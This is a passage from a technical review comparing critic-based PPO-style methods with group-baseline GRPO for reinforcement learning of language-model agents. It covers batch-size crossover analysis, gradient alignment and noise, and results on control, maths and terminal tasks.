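| SWE-bench Verified | 23.0 | – | 27.0 | 29.8 |

Stricter clipping accounts for most of SAO's improvement over ordinary GRPO. It added 8 to 16 points in maths, while the other changes added about 4. Ordinary GRPO collapsed at about step 160, so its scores come from before the collapse. SAO's lead in software repair is 14 problems out of 500, and Hou and colleagues do not report how much that result varies between training runs.

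SAO and the stabilised version of GRPO performed about equally for the first 400 steps, and SAO did better only after that. A trial as short as T1's would not have shown this difference. SAO also used 128 different tasks per update, compared with GRPO's 16, and did not have to wait for groups to finish, so its lead could come from more varied or fresher data as well as from better credit for individual turns.

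The critic was essential when each task had only one attempt. When Hou and colleagues replaced it with the average of the last eight rewards for the same task, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 79.8%, well below GRPO with the stricter clipping. The critic's training also affected the scores. SAO scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 69.8% on BeyondAIME with one critic update instead of two, and 90.6% and 74.5% with the critic's attention layers unfrozen. Each version did worse than the stabilised GRPO on one of the two benchmarks.

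SAO's results also conflict with Turn-PPO's finding that a critic works better when it treats a whole turn as one action. After 400 steps, a token-level critic reached 89.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 85.8% and 87.3% for two turn-level versions. The choice of $\lambda$ may explain the difference. SAO adjusts it to the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{1.5\,l}, \qquad \lambda^{l} \approx e^{-2/3} \approx 0.51$$

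About half of the final reward therefore reaches the first token, however long the response, whereas almost none would with a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95. This removes one of the main reasons for making the critic predict once per turn.

Much of SAO's benefit depends on preparing the critic. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without its large pretraining stage and found that it consistently lagged behind GRPO early in training, in both single-turn reasoning and multi-turn agent tasks. The paper attributes this to the untrained critic. It instead uses a group-relative signal while the critic learns, then switches once to single attempts. It reports that this matches or beats GRPO early in training and reaches a higher level later. Once the critic was accurate, it helped assign credit over long tool interactions but added little in single-turn reasoning. This gives some direct support to the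 claim that critics matter more on longer tasks.

A critic is also useful where repeated attempts are impossible, for example when an agent learns from live users who each respond once. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed during training. SAO adapted faster than a method whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the old preference.

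The developers of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO, which includes a critic, in its agent training. Hou and colleagues do not compare SAO with GRPO at that scale. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes GRPO as especially common in agent training and argues that rewarding only the final outcome can be enough for long tasks.

### Uninformative groups on hard tasks

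T1's first argument against GRPO is that hard tasks often produce groups in which every attempt fails, and the agent learns nothing from such groups. Ivison and colleagues did find that all attempts failed in roughly 40% of groups. Their code replaces these groups, so it needs about 430 attempts to obtain the 256 for one update, even if all the remaining groups have mixed results.

A critic does not make failures on hard tasks much more informative. Suppose an agent makes 512 attempts at tasks it solves 5% of the time. It will succeed about 26 times whether it tries 512 tasks once or 64 tasks eight times. A critic that has learned the success rate gives each failure an advantage of −0.05 and each success +0.95, so the update still depends mainly on the 26 successes. For tasks the agent never solves, an accurate critic predicts zero and the advantage is zero, as in GRPO. A critic that bootstraps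 could recognise progress within a failed attempt, but T1's does not.

T1's training history suggests that the reward was responsible instead. With a critic and a binary reward, the model never matched the supervised checkpoint. Counting the checks passed let training distinguish between failed attempts, and a group baseline can use that information too. The GRPO trial already used this reward, so groups in which every attempt failed should have been less of a problem than in an ordinary GRPO run. They would still have caused some trouble, because the median task has four checks and therefore only five possible scores, so attempts may tie. Yang and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

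Another option is to drop the hardest tasks. *Explore More, Drift Less* reports that LOOP did this in AppWorld because those tasks harmed training. This keeps the remaining groups informative, but the agent gets no practice on the tasks it most needs to learn.

### More tasks or more attempts per task

The second argument is that groups reduce the variety of tasks. With 512 attempts per update, T1 covers 512 tasks, whereas groups of eight would cover 64. More variety helped in RAGEN-2's Sokoban runs, but 32 puzzles with four attempts each did as well as 128 with one. A group method may therefore get most of the benefit if it keeps its groups small.

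Ivison and colleagues instead found an advantage in using fewer tasks with more attempts each. In early experiments with 256 attempts per update, training on 8 tasks with 32 attempts each was less prone to collapse than training on 32 tasks with 8 attempts each. One likely reason is that attempts in a larger group less often all have the same outcome. At a 5% success rate, all attempts fail in 66% of groups of 8 but in only 19% of groups of 32. Their final runs used the larger groups, so 500 updates could cover at most 4,000 of the 13,565 tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model still improved by 9 points.

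Neither result shows how a critic compares, on long tasks, with a group baseline that uses a well-chosen group size. SAO fixed GRPO's group size at eight in its comparison, and T1 does not give the group size for its trial. Separating the effect of task variety from that of baseline quality would require varying the number of tasks under both methods while keeping the number of attempts the same.

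### Waiting for the slowest attempt

The third argument is that a group takes as long as its slowest attempt. If 5% of attempts run close to the time limit, 34% of groups of eight and 81% of groups of 32 contain at least one of them. With independent attempts, the training code can stop waiting for the slow ones. T1's code launches 560 attempts, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest.

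In one update, the code cancelled 48 of 561 attempts, and Yang and colleagues say the cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task. T1 therefore avoids waiting partly by training less on the long tasks that are supposed to justify the critic. A group method could also cancel its slowest attempts and compare the rest, with a similar bias towards quick ones. Yang and colleagues were considering resuming unfinished attempts in a later update, but had not yet shown that this improves the agent.

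Hardware also doesn't have to sit idle while a group finishes. Ivison and colleagues trained asynchronously with groups of 32, so other attempts could continue while a slow one finished. With this approach, some training data comes from older versions of the model, which is the problem SAO addresses. Ivison and colleagues allowed attempts to lag up to four updates behind the current model and still saw large gains in the smaller models.

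How much time a critic saves depends on how long generating attempts takes relative to training. *Let It Flow* cites earlier work in which generation used about 70% of the total resources for training. In T1's main run, generation took about 16 minutes per update and training about 41, with two 122-billion-parameter networks alternating on the same devices. Dividing the hardware differently can change these proportions. In an earlier T1 configuration, tripling the number of copies of the model that generated attempts cut generation from 59 minutes to 20. A critic can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed and still lengthen each update, so the fairest measure is the total computing time needed to reach a given score, including the critic's pretraining. Hou and colleagues compare SAO with GRPO by number of updates, and T1's GRPO trial ended too early to compare total computing time.

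## A controlled comparison of PPO and GRPO across batch sizes

T1, SAO and Turn-PPO each compared a critic with a group baseline at a single batch size. Averaging over more trajectories reduces noise but not bias, so larger batches should help a noisy method with little bias more than a biased method with little noise. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei and colleagues at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches. GRPO caught up as batches grew, but it needed larger batches to do so on longer tasks.

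### One objective, three settings

Within each setting, both methods started from the same policy and trained on the same objective. For language models, this objective excluded any token whose probability had fallen below half its value at sampling or risen above five times that value. The methods differed in how they computed advantages and how they distributed trajectories across tasks. GRPO usually made 16 attempts at each task, while PPO made one.

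| | Control tasks | Maths | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small networks trained from scratch | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3.5 4B |
| Longest attempt | 5, 25 or 200 actions | One response of 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| Trajectories per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were HalfCheetah and Pendulum. In Pendulum, the agent swings up a pole and holds it upright. Every episode ran to its full length. The score was the average reward per step, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the agent received it only at the end of the episode, like an outcome reward. The terminal agents worked on the Tmax tasks and took 26 to 30 turns on average.

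Like SAO, the PPO runs used length-adaptive $\lambda$, a technique from a 2025 method called VAPO, but with an adjustable constant $\alpha$ in place of SAO's 1.5:

$$\lambda(H) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

Here $H$ is the number of actions in the trajectory, which for a language model means tokens. In a long trajectory, the final reward reaches the first action with a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of length. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a 4,000-token response has a $\lambda$ of 0.9995, and $0.9995^{4000} \approx 0.14$. The study also used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, which is heavily bootstrapped, the weight is about 0.00005, so early actions get nearly all their credit from the critic's predictions. The other two settings are lightly bootstrapped, and the weight rises to 0.51 at $\alpha = 1.5$.

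### Alignment and noise scale

To explain why batch size should matter, Wei and colleagues ask how closely an estimated gradient matches the direction of the true gradient $g$. They measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ignore the gradient's length because common optimisers such as AdamW largely rescale it.

Let $\hat g$ be the gradient estimated from one trajectory and $V$ its variance. Two numbers then describe a method:

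$$c = \cos\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\, g\right), \qquad v = \frac{V}{\left\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\right\|^2}$$

The alignment $c$ is the cosine similarity that the method would reach with unlimited trajectories. The noise scale $v$ is the number of trajectories at which the random part of the averaged gradient is as large as the systematic part. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, the expected cosine similarity is approximately

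$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + v/B}}$$

The square root appears because noise lengthens the batch gradient without changing, on average, its component along $g$. The noise multiplies the gradient's mean squared length by $1 + v/B$. When $B$ is far below $v$, quadrupling the batch size roughly doubles the similarity. Adding trajectories has little effect once $B$ is far above $v$, because the similarity is already close to its maximum, $c$.

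Bootstrapping tends to lower both numbers because the critic's predictions are less noisy than final rewards but may be wrong. Dr. GRPO's alignment is exactly 1, while ordinary GRPO's can fall below 1 because it divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.6$ and $v = 500$, while GRPO has $c = 0.9$ and $v = 4{,}000$. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $B$ gives the crossover batch size:

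$$B^* = \frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2\, v_{\text{GRPO}} - c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\, v_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}^2 - c_{\text{PPO}}^2} = \frac{0.36 \times 4000 - 0.81 \times 500}{0.81 - 0.36} = 2300$$

The table adds a more lightly bootstrapped PPO with $c = 0.85$ and $v = 2{,}000$:

| Trajectories per update | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
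| 512 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 2,300 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 8,192 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 32,768 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Heavy bootstrapping is best with small batches, but it stops improving at about 0.6. Light bootstrapping does somewhat worse with small batches but stays ahead of GRPO until the batch size reaches about 14,500. If both methods had ten times as much noise, GRPO would overtake it at a batch size ten times as large.

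### Why longer tasks can be noisier

The simplest gradient estimate multiplies a trajectory's final reward by a sum of $H$ terms, one for each action. Each term is the parameter change that would make its action more likely. Given everything that happened before the action, this term averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The terms for different actions are therefore uncorrelated, and the mean squared length of their sum is the sum of their separate mean squared lengths. If none of these exceeds $C$, the total is at most $CH$. A reward between 0 and 1 cannot increase it, so

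$$V \le CH, \qquad v \le \frac{CH}{\|g\|^2} - 1$$

The noise scale can therefore grow at most linearly with the horizon, provided the true gradient does not shrink as tasks get longer. If the total reward could also grow with the number of steps, the squared reward would add a factor of $H^2$, and the upper bound on $V$ would grow as $H^3$.

This is an upper limit for an estimate with no baseline. It does not cover GRPO's group mean or PPO's bootstrapped advantages, and it does not require noise to grow at all. Wei and colleagues therefore measured GRPO's noise scale in the control tasks:

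| | 5 actions | 25 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 13 | 447 | 533 |
| HalfCheetah | 144 | 1,949 | 4,032 |

Longer episodes were noisier in both tasks, but not in proportion to their length. From 5 to 25 actions, noise grew much faster than episode length. From 25 to 200 actions, an eightfold increase, noise rose by only 19% in Pendulum and about doubled in HalfCheetah. At the same length, HalfCheetah was 4 to 11 times noisier than Pendulum. HalfCheetah requires six controls per step instead of one, but the tasks also differ in dynamics and rewards.

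### Results in the control tasks

In the table below, a method leads if its average score is more than two standard errors above the other's. "GRPO from 256" means that GRPO led at 256 trajectories per update and at every larger size tested. "Tie from 256" means that PPO no longer led at 256 or any larger size tested, and that the two methods tied at the largest.

| Task and horizon | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
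|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO leads throughout the largest sizes |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO leads at the largest size | PPO leads at the largest size |

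These are the only experiments in the study that change the horizon and keep the rest of the task fixed, and they support the view that critics matter more on longer tasks. In Pendulum, GRPO's crossover against heavily bootstrapped PPO rose from 4 to 256 to 65,536 trajectories as the horizon grew. The last figure is imprecise because batch sizes increased in factors of four and 65,536 was the largest tested.

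Between 25 and 200 actions, the crossover moved by a factor of 256, while GRPO's noise scale rose by only 19%. Under the crossover formula, that rise can't explain the whole shift, so PPO's alignment or noise would have to change as well. For instance, if PPO's alignment were closer to GRPO's in the longer task, the formula's denominator would be smaller and the crossover would occur at a larger batch size.

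A large enough batch can sometimes remove the need for a critic, even at long horizons. It did in Pendulum with 200 actions, but in HalfCheetah at the same horizon, lightly bootstrapped PPO stayed ahead of GRPO at every batch size up to 65,536. De Oliveira and colleagues concluded from similar tasks that long horizons require a critic.

Wei and colleagues checked their explanation by estimating the true gradient from about two million trajectories at each of many points in training. They measured $c$ and $v$ once, with batches of 65,536, and used the formula to predict the cosine similarity at six smaller sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always below GRPO's after the first few hundred updates, and PPO's noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. Heavily bootstrapped PPO also lost more alignment as training continued.

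The formula describes gradients well but explains less fully which agent ends up better. With an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,032, GRPO's expected similarity in HalfCheetah is 0.97 at 65,536 trajectories. PPO could improve on that only slightly, yet it still produced a better agent. One possible reason is that the researchers measured GRPO's gradient on PPO-trained policies, whereas GRPO's own training may have led to policies that were harder to improve. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing gradients at a fixed policy does not guarantee performance over many updates.

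Setting $\lambda = 1$, which removes bootstrapping altogether, made almost no difference. PPO then scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size. The lead of lightly bootstrapped PPO in these tasks therefore comes mostly from using the critic as a baseline that changes during an attempt, not from crediting good actions in attempts that later fail.

The critic had an unusual advantage here because the final score is a running average and the critic received the reward earned so far as an input. It could subtract the part of the score already determined by earlier actions, whereas GRPO credits later actions with that part too. A software repair task that is scored only as pass or fail gives no reward along the way. The closest equivalent there is a critic that detects when an attempt can no longer succeed, so the control results may overstate how much a critic helps agents.

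The control experiments also tested GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation. The two versions scored within 0.003 of each other except in Pendulum with 25 actions, where the undivided version did better. Late in training on that task, the 95th percentile of the standard deviation across starting positions was 657 times the 5th, and dividing by it gave positions with almost nothing left to learn as much weight as the rest. With rewards of 1 or 0 and groups of 16, the standard deviation of a group containing both rewards is between 0.24 and 0.5, so this problem is much milder.

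### Results in maths and terminal tasks

The maths scores below are average accuracy in per cent over five benchmarks. The untrained model scored 20.0%.

| Trajectories per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
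| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

Heavily bootstrapped PPO behaved much as the theory predicts. It gained only 1.0 point as the batch grew from 64 to 4,096 trajectories per update, while GRPO gained 3.2 and overtook it. The tie between GRPO and the lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO is harder to interpret. None of them changed by more than 0.2 points between the two largest batches, so they may have tied because the model had learned about as much as it could from these problems.

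Each terminal agent's score is the average of its results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite, a second set of terminal tasks. The standard errors come from eight evaluations of each agent.

| Trajectories per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 ± 0.7 | 33.8 ± 0.9 | 32.0 ± 0.5 |
| 512 | 32.9 ± 0.5 | 37.5 ± 0.9 | 38.8 ± 0.6 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 ± 0.6 | 39.1 ± 0.9 | 38.5 ± 0.7 |

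PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods finished within 0.6 points of each other at the largest. The starting model scored 18.0%. GRPO was not a weak baseline, since the 4-billion-parameter agent that Ivison and colleagues released scored 30.3% in the same evaluation. T1's PPO runs used 512 trajectories per update, and PPO also led at that size here.

The terminal comparison consists of nine training runs, one for each cell of the table. The standard errors measure how much an agent's score varies between evaluations, not between training runs. The validation tasks give some idea of the uncertainty. The PPO run that led GRPO by 5.9 points on the benchmarks was only 0.8 points ahead on 500 validation tasks (62.3% and 61.5%), a tie by the study's criterion. The PPO run with $\alpha = 0.5$ is more convincing, because it led by 4.6 points on the benchmarks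 and 5.1 on the validation tasks. Both versions of PPO also scored higher than GRPO on both sets of tasks at 128 trajectories.

PPO's lead could come partly from covering more tasks per update. At 128 trajectories per update, PPO covered 128 tasks and GRPO covered eight. The code also dropped groups with identical rewards without replacing them. If every trajectory failed in about 40% of groups, as in Tmax, about three of GRPO's eight tasks would have contributed nothing to the update.

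Task variety seems to matter little in maths. Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent (*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026) trained GRPO on half as many problems with twice as many attempts per problem, keeping the number of responses per update the same, and got similar learning curves. Wei and colleagues measured gradients for different group sizes in maths and the control tasks. At 4,096 trajectories, groups of 16 gave GRPO a cosine similarity within 0.015 of the best group size. They did not repeat this check with terminal agents, whose smallest batches contained very few tasks.

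Wei and colleagues also point out that GRPO needed a larger batch to catch up with PPO in terminal tasks than in maths. Against PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$, it caught up somewhere between 256 and 1,024 trajectories in maths and between 512 and 2,048 in terminal tasks. These ranges overlap, so the two thresholds could be the same. With $\alpha = 1.5$ the ranges are separate, at 64 to 256 in maths and 512 to 2,048 in terminal tasks. However, the two settings differ in model, data and type of task as well as horizon, and the study reports no alignment or noise scale for terminal agents. It therefore shows that PPO can have an advantage on multi-turn tasks, but not that the number of turns is the reason.

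### A critic that receives the grading tests

PPO's critic received information that the agent did not, and that may not be available in other settings. In maths, this was the reference answer and a worked solution. In the terminal tasks, it was the grading tests and the target state of the machine. All of this information meets the condition that Venkatraman and colleagues give for an unbiased baseline.

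An appendix compares this critic with an ordinary one in maths, with $\alpha = 1.5$. The two predicted the reward about equally well near the start of a response. At the last token, after the first 100 training steps, the critic with the solution explained 97% of the variance and the ordinary one 53%. Yet the policies they trained differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems and 0.3 on the benchmark average. In T1's pilot runs, too, a critic that predicted rewards much better did not produce a noticeably better model.

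This does not settle the question for terminal agents, because a maths response is a single turn and few tokens are left to judge by the time the privileged critic has the most information. In the multi-turn Sudoku experiment of Venkatraman and colleagues, only the critic that received the solution beat the group mean. PPO's lead in the terminal tasks could likewise depend on giving its critic the grading tests.

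### What a critic costs

Wei and colleagues estimated each run's computing time in hours on an H100 graphics processor. PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 trajectories per update matched the accuracy of GRPO with 512 in 91 hours instead of 342. At 2,048 trajectories, PPO's critic no longer saved computing time, and GRPO matched the accuracy of both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less.

These figures leave out the critic's pretraining, which is done once and takes about 50 hours for terminal agents and half an hour for maths. Adding all of it to the small PPO run brings the total to 141 hours, still 41% of GRPO's 342. The pretraining time per run is lower if several runs share the critic, as they did in this study.

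Pretraining also required data. The critic learned from 16,000 trajectories (250 updates of 64), all generated by the untrained agent. The small PPO run used 25,600 more, so PPO used 1.6 times as many trajectories in total as the GRPO run it beat at the same batch size. At 512 trajectories per update, pretraining added only 16% to the total, so the extra data is a less likely explanation for PPO's lead there.

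The estimate excludes processor time in the sandboxes, which grows with the number of attempts and would add to the computing time of GRPO's larger batches. It also excludes idle hardware, so it does not test T1's argument that groups waste time waiting for their slowest member. It does subtract the training computation GRPO skips on groups with identical rewards. Generation accounted for about 80% of GRPO's estimated computing time in terminal tasks, so generating fewer trajectories can offset the computation a second network adds.

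A smaller critic could change how PPO compares with GRPO at large batch sizes. Wei and colleagues gave their critic the same underlying network as the policy and did not vary its size. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a set of lightweight critics, each trained on a separate share of the prompts, to keep PPO practical for large reasoning models.

### Equal updates, unequal amounts of data

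Every terminal run stopped after 200 updates, so the runs with larger batches also trained on more data. GRPO used 25,600 trajectories at the smallest batch size and 409,600 at the largest. It may have caught up because each gradient was more accurate, or because it had 16 times as much data. With 409,600 trajectories, the small-batch run could have made 3,200 updates.

Li, Wang and colleagues argue that comparisons between batch sizes should use the same number of samples, not the same number of updates. In their GRPO experiments on maths, they scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Runs with 512 to 8,192 responses per update then reached similar accuracy after the same total number of responses, but runs with larger batches did not. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses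 to reach the same score.

Wei and colleagues used a policy learning rate of $10^{-6}$ in all their language-model runs. Under the square-root rule, the rate would be four times as high at 2,048 trajectories as at 128. The largest PPO and GRPO runs may therefore have learned less than they could have. A less noisy gradient may also allow a higher learning rate, so using the same rate for both methods does not guarantee a fair comparison.

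The batch size of 2,048 is therefore not a fixed threshold at which terminal agents stop benefiting from a critic. GRPO might also catch up with PPO through longer training with smaller batches, although small, noisy updates might make the agent collapse first. In *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues split GRPO's noise into differences between prompts and differences between attempts at the same prompt. This split could help developers decide whether an agent needs more tasks or larger groups before they add a critic.
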